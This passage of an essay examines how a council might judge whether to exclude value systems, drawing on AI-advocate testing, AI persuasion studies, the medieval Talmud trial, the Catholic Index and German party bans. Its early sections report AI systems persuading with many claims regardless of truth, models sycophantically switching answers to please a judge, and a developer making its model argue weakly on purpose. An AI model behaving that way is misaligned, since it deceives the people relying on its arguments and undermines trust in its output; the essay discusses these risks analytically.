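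The ideological Turing test, in which believers try to distinguish an outsider's statement of their view from statements by fellow believers, suits a model because a model can write as many passages as the test needs. But believers might recognise the model's passages by their polish or length, so the organisers should set a common length and have an editor tidy everyone's grammar. The questions should concern situations that the sect's writings don't discuss, because otherwise the model could pass by repeating scripture. For example, the members and the model could each explain what parents should do if the engineering would make a child devout but unable to feel joy.

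Twenty passages are too few to show that a model is faithful. A reader who can spot the model 60% of the time would get fifteen or more right only about 13% of the time, so most such readers would seem to be guessing. If fifty of these readers each judged twenty passages, together they would get about 600 of the 1,000 right, far more than guessing would explain.

The organisers should also include some deliberately softened passages. If believers can't identify those, the test is too easy for the result to be good evidence about the model. They should also measure how often believers mistake each other's statements for the model's, since a strict member may think a moderate's sincere statement is fake.

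Believers who identify the model should explain how they recognized it. A comment on style, such as "too many commas", doesn't matter, but "we would never call it a choice" identifies a sentence that the model must change. Opponents of the movement could still distort the results by pretending to be members.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A faithful advocate may also be too persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had time to prepare and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more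 than that. In another experiment, an AI system raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

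These claims persuaded people whether or not they were true, which should worry a council. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

Nobody contradicted the AI in these conversations, so they resemble the single-adviser experiments more than a debate. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive models helped the judge when two of them opposed each other, but their debaters had strict word limits and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Without word limits, an opponent may not have time to answer every claim. Suppose an advocate makes 37 claims, about a tenth of them false, and the opponent has time to check only twelve, chosen at random. On average, two or three false claims will go unchallenged. If the advocate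 may make only twelve claims, the opponent can check them all.

Both sides should have the same limit on the number of claims, give a source for each claim, and have access to equally capable models. If the council's officials argue unaided against an AI advocate, a dangerous movement might escape exclusion because its advocate writes faster. If only the council used AI, a movement with an unaided human lawyer would be at the same disadvantage.

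Delay may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Judges could confirm a permanent exclusion in a second vote some months after the hearing, with the written record in front of them so that they don't forget the good arguments along with the bad.

### Who trains the advocate

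The party that wants an exclusion may also own the model that argues against it. Hackenburg's team point out that whoever builds the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for, and so bias a contest even if both sides have equal access. A developer on the council could make its model refuse to argue the case against exclusion, or argue it slightly less well than the model is able to.

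An AI advocate's bias need not be deliberate. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) argues that models take on their creators' ideology, and warns that questionnaires may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. So a council couldn't establish that an AI advocate was neutral by asking for its opinions.

Training a model on one subject can also affect its answers on others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports that a model trained on right-leaning answers about guns gave right-leaning answers about the economy about 55% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on left-leaning answers about guns. Training a model to reject a violent sect might similarly make it a worse advocate for a peaceful one.

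The obvious remedy is to use an advocate from a developer with no stake in the exclusion, but there may not be one, since the few companies that build the most capable models may share the council's opinion of the movement. Using separate developers also makes it harder to match the two sides in strength. Irving and colleagues would match them by having a model debate a copy of itself, but two copies share the same blind spots.

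The council could hold the written debate twice, with the models swapping sides the second time and either the same judges or a separate panel for each debate. If the judges favour whichever side has the stronger model, the verdicts show which model argues better and don't help the council assess the movement. If both verdicts are the same, the difference in strength probably didn't decide them. Both models might still argue badly for the movement, so swapping sides doesn't replace the test with believers.

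Holders who can choose their human representative should be able to choose their model too. They could try several on the same question and pick the one that states their view best, or adapt a publicly available model. The experiment on slanted training suggests that adapting one might not take much work, though the resulting advocate could hide whatever embarrasses the leaders. The council shouldn't tell the models what the judges believe. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models that could choose their side often abandoned their own answer for the one they expected the judge to like. An advocate with a fixed side can't switch, but it might concede points to please the judge.

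Publishing the transcripts would let believers and outside experts check whether the AI advocate conceded points or softened its case. Hackenburg's team released only 24 example conversations, because the rest often contained personal data and could help others train more persuasive models. Hearing transcripts raise the same problems, and they might also contain the best case anyone has written for a cruel doctrine. The council could remove witnesses' names and show the most dangerous passages only to the believers' representatives and an independent reviewer. It should still publish its instructions to the advocate, so that everyone can see whether it asked for a gentle approach.

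## Judging books: the procedure of the Catholic Index

Any advocate, human or machine, may have to argue before judges who are certain they already know the truth. The Catholic Church judged books with that certainty for centuries. It claimed authority to teach the true faith and believed that reading a bad book could lead to damnation. Yet in 1753 a pope issued rules that made it harder for his own officials to ban books. Five centuries earlier, officials in Paris had condemned the Talmud with few such safeguards.

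### The Talmud on trial

The Talmud is the collection of rabbinic law and commentary by which medieval Jews lived. In the 1230s Nicholas Donin, a convert from Judaism, brought Pope Gregory IX thirty-five charges against it. *The Trial and Condemnation of the Talmud* (Chazan, 2011) sorts these charges by subject. The first nine attacked the whole book. Jews believed that God had given Moses an oral law as well as a written one, and that the Talmud recorded the oral law. Donin called the Talmud a human invention that Jews preferred to God's real law. Most of the other charges concerned particular passages, which he said let Jews break their oaths to Christians, insulted Jesus, Mary and the Church, and told foolish stories about God.

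In June 1239 Gregory ordered the archbishops of France to seize the Jews' books on a Saturday in the following Lent, while their owners were in the synagogue. He told churchmen in Paris to burn any that contained such errors.

The hearing took place in Paris in 1240, and the two sides left very different records of it. In the Hebrew account, Donin prosecutes and Rabbi Yehiel of Paris answers him. Yehiel says the Talmud is more than fifteen centuries old, and that St Jerome knew its teachings and never complained. He accepts Donin's quotations but disputes their meaning, and says the Jesus in them is a different man. The Latin record lists what Yehiel and another rabbi supposedly confessed, and calls his claim about Jesus a lie. *The Trial of 1240 against the Talmud* (2022) points out that the Latin record reads like an interrogation by inquisitors and never mentions Donin. So it isn't clear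 whether the rabbis could argue with their accuser or only answer officials who worked from his list.

The judges condemned the Talmud, and about two years later the authorities burned twenty-four cartloads of manuscripts, according to the University of Texas' *Talmud Burning*. Scholars in Paris didn't make a long Latin translation until around 1245, so judges who couldn't read the original had condemned it from extracts.

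Pope Innocent IV, Gregory's successor, endorsed the condemnation in 1244. Jewish leaders then told him that the Church had long promised to let them practise their religion, and that they couldn't do so without the Talmud. In 1247 he ordered his legate in France, Odo of Châteauroux, to look at the books again and return those that did no harm to the Christian faith. Chazan sees this as a major change, because the Pope had dropped the charge that the Talmud was intolerable in itself and kept only the complaints about particular passages, which a censor could cut out.

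But Odo, whom the Pope had asked for the review, had been present as chancellor of the University of Paris when the rabbis answered the charges in 1240. To clear the books, he would have had to admit a mistake of his own. In a letter included in *Odo of Chateauroux on the Jewish Talmud*, he told Innocent that it would shame the papacy to return books it had so solemnly burned, because "such tolerance would seem to mean approval". On 15 May 1248, after consulting advisers he had picked himself, he declared the books "unworthy of tolerance".

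Banning the Talmud came closer to excluding a value system than most book bans do, because Jews couldn't follow their own values without it. In his order, Innocent at least asked the right question, whether removing some passages would be enough. Later popes kept to the policy of removing passages, while the kings of France kept forbidding Jews to own the Talmud at all.

### Benedict XIV's procedure

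Printing gave the Church far more books to monitor. In 1559 the Roman Inquisition published the first list called an Index, which banned everything that certain authors had written or would write. According to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*, the Council of Trent replaced it in 1564 with a milder list and ten general rules. In 1571 Pius V created the Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals with expert advisers called consultors. The Inquisition continued to judge some books.

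By the middle of the eighteenth century, Catholic authors were complaining that Rome banned their books carelessly and without hearing them. Benedict XIV, who had once been the devil's advocate in canonisation cases, had also examined books for both bodies. He thought the complaints unjust, but answered them in July 1753 with a constitution called *Sollicita ac provida*. The canon lawyer Boudinhon, in *La nouvelle législation de l'Index*, printed the Latin text with a French translation in 1899. Under its rules, a book that came before the Congregation of the Index went through six stages:

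1. Somebody denounces the book to the Congregation's secretary. The text doesn't limit who may do this, but the secretary must ask for the accuser's reasons.
2. The secretary reads the book and consults two advisers, whom the Pope or the cardinal in charge has approved. They consider whether it deserves censure.
3. If it seems to, an expert in the book's subject writes a report and gives a page number for every objection.
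4. Six consultors and the Pope's theologian compare the report with the book.
5. The cardinals reach a decision.
6. The secretary gives the Pope a full account of the case, and no ban takes effect unless the Pope agrees.

A Catholic author had further protection. If the first examiner wanted a ban, a second had to read the book, even if all the consultors agreed with the first. The second examiner saw the first report without the first examiner's name, so that he could disagree more freely. If he disagreed, a third examiner read the book and both reports, again without the examiners' names. If the third supported the consultors' original opinion, the case went straight to the cardinals. Otherwise the consultors voted again before the cardinals decided.

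The extra readings began only when an examiner wanted to condemn, so they protected authors more than readers. Suppose each examiner has an independent 30% chance of misjudging a book, a favourable first report ends the case, and the cardinals follow the majority of the examiners. The chance that they ban a harmless book is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 15%

instead of 30% with a single examiner. The chance that they clear a harmful one rises from 30% to about 36%. For a decision as serious as a permanent exclusion, that is a good exchange. The real gain was probably smaller, because the second examiner had read the first one's arguments and may have been swayed by them.

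Benedict also told the officials to remember an older option, a ban "until corrected". If a Catholic author had a good reputation and there was no serious obstacle, the Congregation was to withhold its decree and tell him, or someone acting for him, what to cut or change. If he published a corrected edition, the Congregation dropped the decree. If many copies of the first edition were already in circulation, it banned only that edition and said so. The Congregation published the full decree only if the author refused or nobody responded on his behalf.

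This works like a restriction short of exclusion, though a sect can't give up a doctrine as easily as an author can cut a chapter.

### Whether to hear the author

Benedict answered at length the complaint that Rome judged authors in their absence. He said the Congregation didn't need to summon the author because it was protecting readers, not putting him on trial. If the ban damaged the author's reputation, Benedict argued, it did so only indirectly. He also thought the examiners would already have considered anything the author could say for himself.

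The last claim is the weakest, because a hostile examiner may never think of objections like those Rabbi Yehiel made to Donin's readings. Even the Pope seems not to have relied on the claim completely. He strongly wished that, when a Catholic author was well known and his book could be useful once corrected, the Congregation would hear him if he wanted to speak, or appoint one of its consultors to defend the book. But this was only a wish, and it left out unknown authors, who needed a defender most.

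Secrecy made a defence harder, because everyone involved had to keep silent about the case. The secretary could show an author the objections if he asked, but without the names of the accuser and the examiner. An author who didn't know that Rome was examining his book could hardly ask. The published decrees seldom gave reasons. Boudinhon concluded that readers should presume a banned book to be gravely harmful until somebody proved otherwise.

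### How to read a suspect book

The constitution also set rules for how examiners should read, and these would suit a council almost unchanged. An examiner had to give the Congregation a fair account of the book without pressing for a ban at all costs. If he found he didn't know the subject, he had to say so and ask to be replaced. He had to put aside loyalty to his nation, family, religious order and school of thought, and remember that Catholics disagreed about many things that one school considered certain.

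The examiner also had to read the whole book and compare its parts, since an author may explain clearly in one place what he put badly in another. He couldn't condemn a book on one or two sentences taken out of context, so Donin's list of extracts would have failed these rules. If an ambiguous phrase came from a Catholic with a sound reputation, the examiner had to be fair and take it in a good sense as far as he could.

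Another of Benedict's instructions was much less generous to writers who described dangerous doctrines without refuting them and said that they were only reporting other people's opinions. He called this a clever new way of seducing simple readers, and told examiners to have such books corrected or banned. A council that adopted this rule would punish anyone who explained a hated value system accurately, including the advocate it had appointed to do so.

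### Who got no protection

None of this applied to a heretic who deliberately argued against Catholic doctrine, or to a book that encouraged vice. Once an examiner had found the heresy or the immorality, the Congregation could ban the book at once under the rules of Trent. The second of those rules, as summarised in Bridwell Library's *Ten Rules for the Censorship of Texts*, banned every book by the founder of a heresy, whatever its subject. Only Catholics were given the favourable reading of ambiguous phrases.

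The Church's limits on its own power therefore mainly protected people who already accepted its authority. A Catholic who had expressed himself badly got several readers and perhaps a defender, while a Protestant who meant what he wrote might get only one reader. This made sense if the purpose was to find out whether a loyal author had strayed by accident. But a council that decides on exclusions is judging outsiders. If it copied the 1753 rules unchanged, it would read its rivals literally, without the charity it gave its allies.

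The penalties differed too. A banned author could keep his property and remain a Catholic, and the faithful lost one book.

### Old practice or new rules

Benedict insisted that he was inventing very little. According to his text, officials had long followed the same method or an equivalent one, the second examiner was an old custom, and the Congregation had often heard authors in the past. But he had a reason to say so, because if the safeguards were new, the authors who complained about earlier bans had been right. The University of Münster's *Benedikt XIV. und die Reform des Buchzensurverfahrens* introduces an edition of the constitution prepared by the church historian Hubert Wolf and Bernward Schmidt. The edition examines whether the safeguards were new, using archives that the Vatican opened in 1998.

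One earlier case gives the Pope some support. When Rome examined Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* around 1750, the French ambassador negotiated on his behalf, and Montesquieu answered objections in writing. The Congregation still banned the book in 1751. So some authors got a hearing before 1753, at least if an ambassador would speak for them. The constitution clearly added a public text that authors could quote, but it gave them no court in which to enforce it.

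### What the archives show

Before 1998, outsiders could study the bans but knew almost nothing about the books that the censors had examined and cleared. The Index listed only condemned books, which made it look as if every examination ended in a ban. Wolf and his colleagues have since worked through the files of the Inquisition and the Congregation, which also record the acquittals.

One of these was *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against slavery, which Rome examined in 1853. One examiner wanted to ban it and another defended it, and the book never went on the Index. The constitution's rule about a second examiner didn't cover Stowe, because she was a Protestant, but the officials used one anyway.

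The Congregation was less consistent about hearing Catholic authors. In January 1857 it banned the works of Anton Günther, a Viennese priest and philosopher, after several of his followers had travelled to Rome to defend him and two cardinals had supported him. In the same year it banned a book by Jakob Frohschammer, a priest in Munich, who complained that nobody had told him what was wrong with it. Günther's hearing didn't save him, but the contrast suggests that when officials may grant or withhold a safeguard, authors with powerful friends are more likely to get it.

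The most notorious omission from the Index is Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In February 1934 the Holy Office, as the Inquisition was then called, banned *The Myth of the Twentieth Century* by the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg. Later that year it began a wider study of Nazi doctrine. Two Jesuits drew on Hitler's own words to draft a list of errors on race and the state. The officials revised the list and postponed a decision several times, and they never published the planned condemnation. In 1937 Pope Pius XI attacked Nazi racial doctrine in an encyclical, without naming Hitler or his book.

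Wolf attributes the omission of *Mein Kampf* from the Index to Hitler's position as head of government, since the Church taught obedience to lawful authority. The Vatican had also signed a treaty with him in 1933 and feared for Catholics in Germany. A ban would probably have done little to stop Germans from reading the book. The files suggest that the officials readily recognised the doctrine as false but then struggled to decide whether to say so publicly about a ruler with an army. Better examiners would not have made that decision easier. The Holy Office gave no reasons for leaving a book off the list, so nobody outside could challenge the omission.

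### The rules of 1997

The Index lost its legal force in 1966, although the Vatican said it still had moral force. By then the Holy Office had become the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, which continued to examine the work of Catholic theologians. Its current rules, the *Regulations for Doctrinal Examination* (1997), provide for a speaker for the author, or *relator pro auctore*, as did its 1971 rules.

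In an ordinary case, officials appoint at least two experts to study the text, and also choose a speaker for the author. The speaker may read the whole file. He must show the work's merits and help the others understand what the author meant, but also give his opinion of the work's influence. He opens the discussion among the consultors and can answer their comments, then leaves before they vote. Benedict XIV had wished for something like this only in certain cases, but now every author, famous or not, gets a speaker in an ordinary case.

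The author himself receives the list of supposed errors only after the consultors have voted, the cardinals and bishops of the Congregation have decided which objections to make, and the Pope has considered their decision. With the list come an explanation and the documents he needs for his defence. He has three months to reply in writing. He may choose an adviser, if his bishop or religious superior approves, and may get a meeting with the Congregation's delegates.

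A faster procedure applies if a text seems clearly wrong and likely to do grave harm. It has no speaker, and the author gets two months to correct his errors. In either procedure, the author can't appeal if the Congregation finally declares that he has incurred the penalty for heresy.

Critics, including the Jesuit canon lawyer Ladislas Örsy, have objected that the same office investigates, accuses and judges. The speaker is part of this problem, because the author doesn't choose him and can't correct him if he misunderstands the book. The Congregation's defenders can reply that a theologian who teaches in the Church's name has accepted its right to check what he teaches. That reply has some force, but it doesn't apply to holders of a value system who never joined the council that judges them.

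The case of Jacques Dupuis, a Belgian Jesuit who taught in Rome, shows how much a verdict can depend on the rules for reading a book. In 1998 he learned that the Congregation had objections to his book on Christianity and other religions. He sent long replies, and in 2000 he and his adviser, a fellow Jesuit, met the Congregation's head, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger. In its published verdict of 2001, the Congregation found that the book contained serious ambiguities that could lead readers to harmful opinions, but it didn't accuse him of heresy.

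The 1753 rules required examiners to read a respected Catholic's ambiguous phrases in a good sense where they could. The 1997 rules omit this instruction. A council that wants to know what people believe has to ask which meaning they accept, and it can't exclude them for a meaning they reject. An unclear sentence can mislead readers whatever its author meant, which is an argument for the omission, but the remedy for that is to publish a correction.

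## Judging political programmes: party bans before constitutional courts

The Congregation asked what Dupuis's readers might come to believe, whereas a court deciding whether to ban a political party must ask what the party would do with power. The court may dissolve the party before it has done any of those things. No other kind of trial comes as close to judging values. A ban is still less severe than an exclusion would be, because the members lose their organisation and its money but keep their votes, homes and opinions.

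### Militant democracy

In 1937, Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued that democracies should defend themselves by law while they still could, for instance by banning private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties. He called this "militant democracy". Fascists had used free speech, elections and seats in parliament to destroy the democracies that granted them these things. Loewenstein thought fascism was a technique for taking power and hardly a set of ideas, so many of the measures he proposed targeted its methods.

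The philosopher Karl Popper gave a shorter argument in 1945, in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. If a society tolerates even people who would end tolerance, he argued, they may destroy both the society and its tolerance. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant views as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, and he reserved force for movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence. People often quote his argument without these limits, as a licence to ban intolerant views.

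The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite side in 1932, arguing that a democracy which maintains itself against the will of the majority has already stopped being one. A practical objection is that governments may use the power to ban parties against the wrong ones. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), in which German judges refused to ban a far-right party, cites nine cases about parties that Turkey had dissolved. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg upheld only one of those bans. The other eight parties were left-wing or pro-Kurdish, and they won late. Turkey dissolved the United Communist Party in 1991, for example, and the Strasbourg court ruled in its favour in 1998.

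### How Germany bans a party

Under Article 21 of Germany's constitution, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament (the Bundestag or the Bundesrat) may apply for a nationwide ban. The Federal Constitutional Court decides, and six of the eight judges must vote against the party. Until the court has ruled against the party, no official may act against its existence.

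*12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil* counts five applications to ban a party up to 2017. Two succeeded, against the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

A party's rivals normally control all three bodies that can apply to ban it, and would gain from its disappearance. The National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964, complained that it couldn't apply to have its own opponents declared unconstitutional. The judges rejected the complaint, but a council on exclusions should take it seriously. If every participant in the settlement could bring a case on the same grounds, the strongest would have to word those grounds more carefully, because others could use them against it.

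Germany's ground for banning a party is fairly narrow. In 2017 its constitutional court limited the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may therefore campaign for a monarchy, or for replacing parliament with referendums. The court also wrote that the absolute subjugation of a person to a collective, an ideology or a religion violates human dignity. A council should be wary of borrowing that standard, because a monk's vow of obedience might count as a violation.

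### Informants in the leadership

The government and both chambers first applied to ban the NPD in 2001. According to *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017), the case failed chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in the party, reportedly including about 30 of some 200 leading officials. The applicants had quoted antisemitic writing by one informant, Wolfgang Frenz, as evidence against the party.

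In March 2003, four of the seven judges who heard the case wanted to continue, but continuing also required six votes, so the case ended without a ruling on the party's aims.

In 2017 the Court adopted much of what the three had argued. The intelligence services must stop using informants on a party's federal and state executive committees by the time anyone announces an application for a ban. The applicant must show that its evidence doesn't come from informants, and if doubts remain, the judges ignore that evidence. Nobody may spy on the party's legal strategy. A serious breach normally ends the case, though the judges may continue if the danger from the party clearly outweighs the unfairness.

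A council that infiltrates a movement would need the same rules. A paid informant has a reason to supply extreme statements, and if he also helps lead the movement, nobody can tell what it would have said without him.

### A party with bad aims and no prospects

The Bundesrat tried again to ban the NPD in December 2013. Over three days in March 2016, the judges heard from experts on extremism and party officials, among others. The Bundesrat relied partly on criminal convictions of NPD leaders. The judges refused to accept an anonymous list of these convictions, and once they had the names, they obtained the court files in 54 of the 57 cases.

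The judges also had to decide whose words count as the party's. A leader's statement generally does. An ordinary member's counts only if it was political and the party approved or condoned it, and an outsider's usually counts only if the party influenced or endorsed it. Creating a hateful climate doesn't by itself make a party responsible for crimes that others commit in it. The judges may look behind an innocent programme for the party's real aims, but they need evidence that can be attributed to the party. A value system is harder to judge because it may have no leaders or membership list.

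The judges unanimously found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", and that people outside that community would lose most of their rights. The party also worked towards this systematically. But Article 21 applies to a party that "seeks" to abolish the democratic order, and the judges now read "seeks" to require some sign that the party might succeed, which they called potentiality.

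The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), a summary published with the judgment, explains why the court refused to ban the NPD. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election. It had never kept a lasting place in any state parliament, and no other party there would work with it. The judges told the police and criminal courts to deal with any intimidation.

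This departed from the Court's 1956 ruling that it could ban the Communist Party even if the party had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

### Taking away the money

Later in 2017, Germany amended its constitution to allow a milder measure, withdrawing a party's state funding. In 2019, the government and both chambers applied to have the NPD's funding withdrawn. The party, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), didn't attend the hearing, and the judges went ahead without it.

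In January 2024, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously excluded the party Die Heimat, formerly the NPD, from state funding for six years. The court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) explains that a party loses its funding if it takes planned action against the democratic order, whether or not it could succeed. Die Heimat had about 3,200 members at the end of 2020 and won 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election.

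In practice the party lost little, because its poor results in 2021 had already made it ineligible for these funds. It also lost tax breaks, according to the BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024). Applicants may now ask for a funding exclusion in case a ban fails. But if a party meets the conditions for a ban, the judges have to dissolve it and can't choose the milder measure, though a council should be able to.

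### Two bans upheld in Strasbourg

In January 1998 Turkey's constitutional court dissolved Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, for opposing the secular state. Refah had the most seats in parliament and had led the government until the previous summer. According to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, one opinion poll projected that it might win 67% of the vote at the next election. Its official programme was harmless enough, but the evidence came mainly from speeches in which its leaders proposed a separate legal system for each religious community, spoke of introducing Islamic law, and left open whether they would use force.

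In 2001, four of seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights upheld Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party, while the other three thought it disproportionate. All seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber upheld the ban in 2003, as ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* records. They ruled that a state need not wait to act until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans.

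By then, former members of Refah had founded a new party, the AKP, which had dropped the plan for religious law and won the election of November 2002. Supporters of the ban can argue that it made the movement more moderate, while opponents can argue that voters reversed it within five years.

One part of the ruling would be a bad precedent for a settlement. The judges objected to Refah's support for different laws for different faiths, because the state would then sort people by religion and stop protecting them equally. Groups that divide the long-term future might choose a very similar arrangement, so they couldn't treat separate laws as a sign of intolerable values. They could meet part of the judges' objection by letting anyone leave a community.

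The second case, *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), concerned Basque separatist parties that Spain had dissolved in 2003 for supporting ETA, an armed group that killed more than 800 people. The Strasbourg court upheld the ban without asking how large or influential the parties were, as the Federal Constitutional Court points out. ETA was already killing people, so the Strasbourg court did not have to predict whether there would be violence.

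Aralar, a party that wanted an independent Basque country but rejected ETA's violence, stayed legal, so Spain was not banning the wish for independence. The case is closer to a rule about methods than to the exclusion of a value system.

The European Court of Human Rights also accepted that refusing to condemn ETA's attacks could amount to tacit support, given decades of terrorism that all the other parties had condemned. Treating silence as evidence against a value system is risky, because people who hold it may keep quiet out of fear of the killers.

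The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, sets a stricter test for bans than either court. Its 1999 guidelines, which aren't binding, would allow a ban only if a party uses violence, or calls for it, to overthrow the democratic order. A government should also establish that the party is a real danger and that no less drastic measure would work.

| Measure or standard | What the party must do | Danger required | Milder measures |
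|---|---|---|---|
| German ban, since 2017 | Work systematically against the democratic order | Success must be possible | The judges can't choose one instead |
| German funding exclusion | Take planned action against the democratic order | None | It is itself the milder measure |
| Strasbourg | Pursue undemocratic aims or use undemocratic means | A pressing need for a ban, which may come early | Whether a ban is proportionate seldom decides the case |
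| Venice guidelines | Use or advocate violence | A real danger | The government must consider them first |

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court maintains that its test for banning a party is no less strict than that of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Some legal scholars disagree, because the Strasbourg judges have referred to a danger that is "sufficiently established and imminent", while the German test requires only a possibility that the party will succeed.

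### Must an intolerable value system also be dangerous?

The standard of proof alone does not seem to explain why the court declined to ban the NPD in 2017. The judges had no doubt about the party's aims, so they did not risk condemning an innocent party, and by that standard alone even a tiny danger would seem to justify a ban.

The explanation is that a ban, like an exclusion, does harm even when it is justified. Voters lose a choice, for example, and later governments inherit a precedent. Let C be this harm, H the harm if the party succeeds, and q the chance that it will succeed if left alone. Even when everyone is certain about the aims, a ban makes sense only if

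q × H > C, or q > C / H

If the party's success would be 500 times as bad as the ban, the ban is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 0.2%. If the chance is only 0.01%, no amount of proof about the party's aims can justify the ban. The low threshold helps explain why the German judges require only that success be possible, rather than likely. They also have a historical reason, since by the time the Nazis looked likely to win, it was nearly too late to stop them.

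A milder measure has a smaller C, so less danger is needed to justify it. This supports excluding a weak party from public funding, provided the exclusion does some good. Another argument for exclusion, which doesn't depend on danger, is that taxpayers shouldn't have to finance a party that wants to take away their rights.

A council could therefore require danger as well as bad aims, but it would have to ask a different question about danger from the German judges, who asked whether the NPD could take over the country or at least dominate parts of it. They found only one place it dominated, the tiny village of Jamel, where right-wing extremists live in most of the houses, and they called Jamel a special case.

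A settlement that gave every group its own territory would give each one the kind of local dominance that neo-Nazis have in the village of Jamel. A movement that wants to rule everyone else would still need power outside its territory, so the German test, which depends on whether a party could achieve its aims, works well for it. But a movement that wants to torment beings it creates needs no votes or allies. If nobody can enforce a ban on torment in its territory, it is dangerous however few members it has.

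### Alternative for Germany

In the current German dispute, by contrast, few people doubt that Alternative for Germany (AfD) could carry out its aims, since it came second in the federal election of February 2025 with 20.8% of the vote. The dispute is about what those aims are and whether the whole party shares them.

The Bundestag had debated a ban on the AfD in January 2025, the first time it had considered banning a party with seats there. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Történelmi vita a Bundestagban az AfD betiltásáról* (2025), the AfD's Peter Boehringer called its programme beyond reproach. Philipp Amthor, a Christian Democrat, warned that proceedings would make the party look like a martyr. Renate Künast of the Greens said it couldn't be right that the NPD was too small to ban and the AfD too big. The chamber sent the proposal to a committee without a vote.

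In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency reclassified the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist case. The classification would help anyone applying for a ban, though it doesn't ban the party itself or bind the Constitutional Court. The AfD sued three days later. On 26 February 2026 the Cologne administrative court barred the agency from using the new label until the court decides the main case (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026).

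news.at's *Chancen für AfD-Verbotsantrag stehen gut* quotes the reasoning. The judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that they gave the whole party an anti-constitutional character. The judges also weren't convinced that "remigration", a word the party often uses, meant mass deportations that would include German citizens, according to Dagens' *Court finds evidence insufficient for nationwide extremist label*.

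In a legal opinion published in June, the Society for Civil Rights, a campaigning organisation, challenged this view of the party. It argues that no faction in the AfD publicly opposes the radicals any more, and that the party often expels members but does not expel the prominent radicals. That is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether a party condones what its members say, but no court has tested it yet.

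The answer may also differ between branches. Five of the sixteen states classify their own branch of the AfD as extremist, and in Thuringia the classification is legally final, as the state's interior minister says in Deutschlandfunk's *CDU-Innenpolitiker Henrichmann mahnt zu Zurückhaltung mit Blick auf mögliches AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). He proposed banning individual branches. Kommersant's *Конституционный суд Германии попросили запретить часть партии «АдГ»* (2026) reports that in August the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, called for a ban in four states. A partial ban at least spares branches that nobody has proved a case against, and a council judging a divided movement should have the same option.

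By early December 2026 nobody had applied for any ban on the AfD. Many Social Democrats, Greens and members of the Left want to prepare an application, but the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies are mostly sceptical. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, wants to defeat the AfD by governing well. Several of his colleagues are waiting for the main hearing in Cologne, which starts on 10 March 2027. Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects an application in 2027, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026).

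By the time a party is dangerous enough to ban, it can also have the power to help prevent the application. Künast only hints at this risk of waiting in her complaint. The AfD's Ulrich Siegmund is standing for premier of Saxony-Anhalt in a vote on 8 December. If he wins, his government will take part in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply for a ban. A settlement could avoid this problem by letting any one of its members bring a case, as long as an independent body first rejects the hopeless ones.

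dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes two narrower precautions taken by German governments. The conference of state interior ministers used to need unanimity, but thirteen of the sixteen can now decide, so a single AfD minister couldn't block the rest. The Bundestag has also passed a bill that would allow limits on sharing intelligence with a state if sharing it would seriously harm vital security interests. Neither measure requires anyone to prove what the AfD believes, and both could apply to other parties. Dobrindt said he was also thinking of Berlin, where the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats are negotiating a coalition.

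## Banning organisations first and reviewing later: terrorist lists in national law

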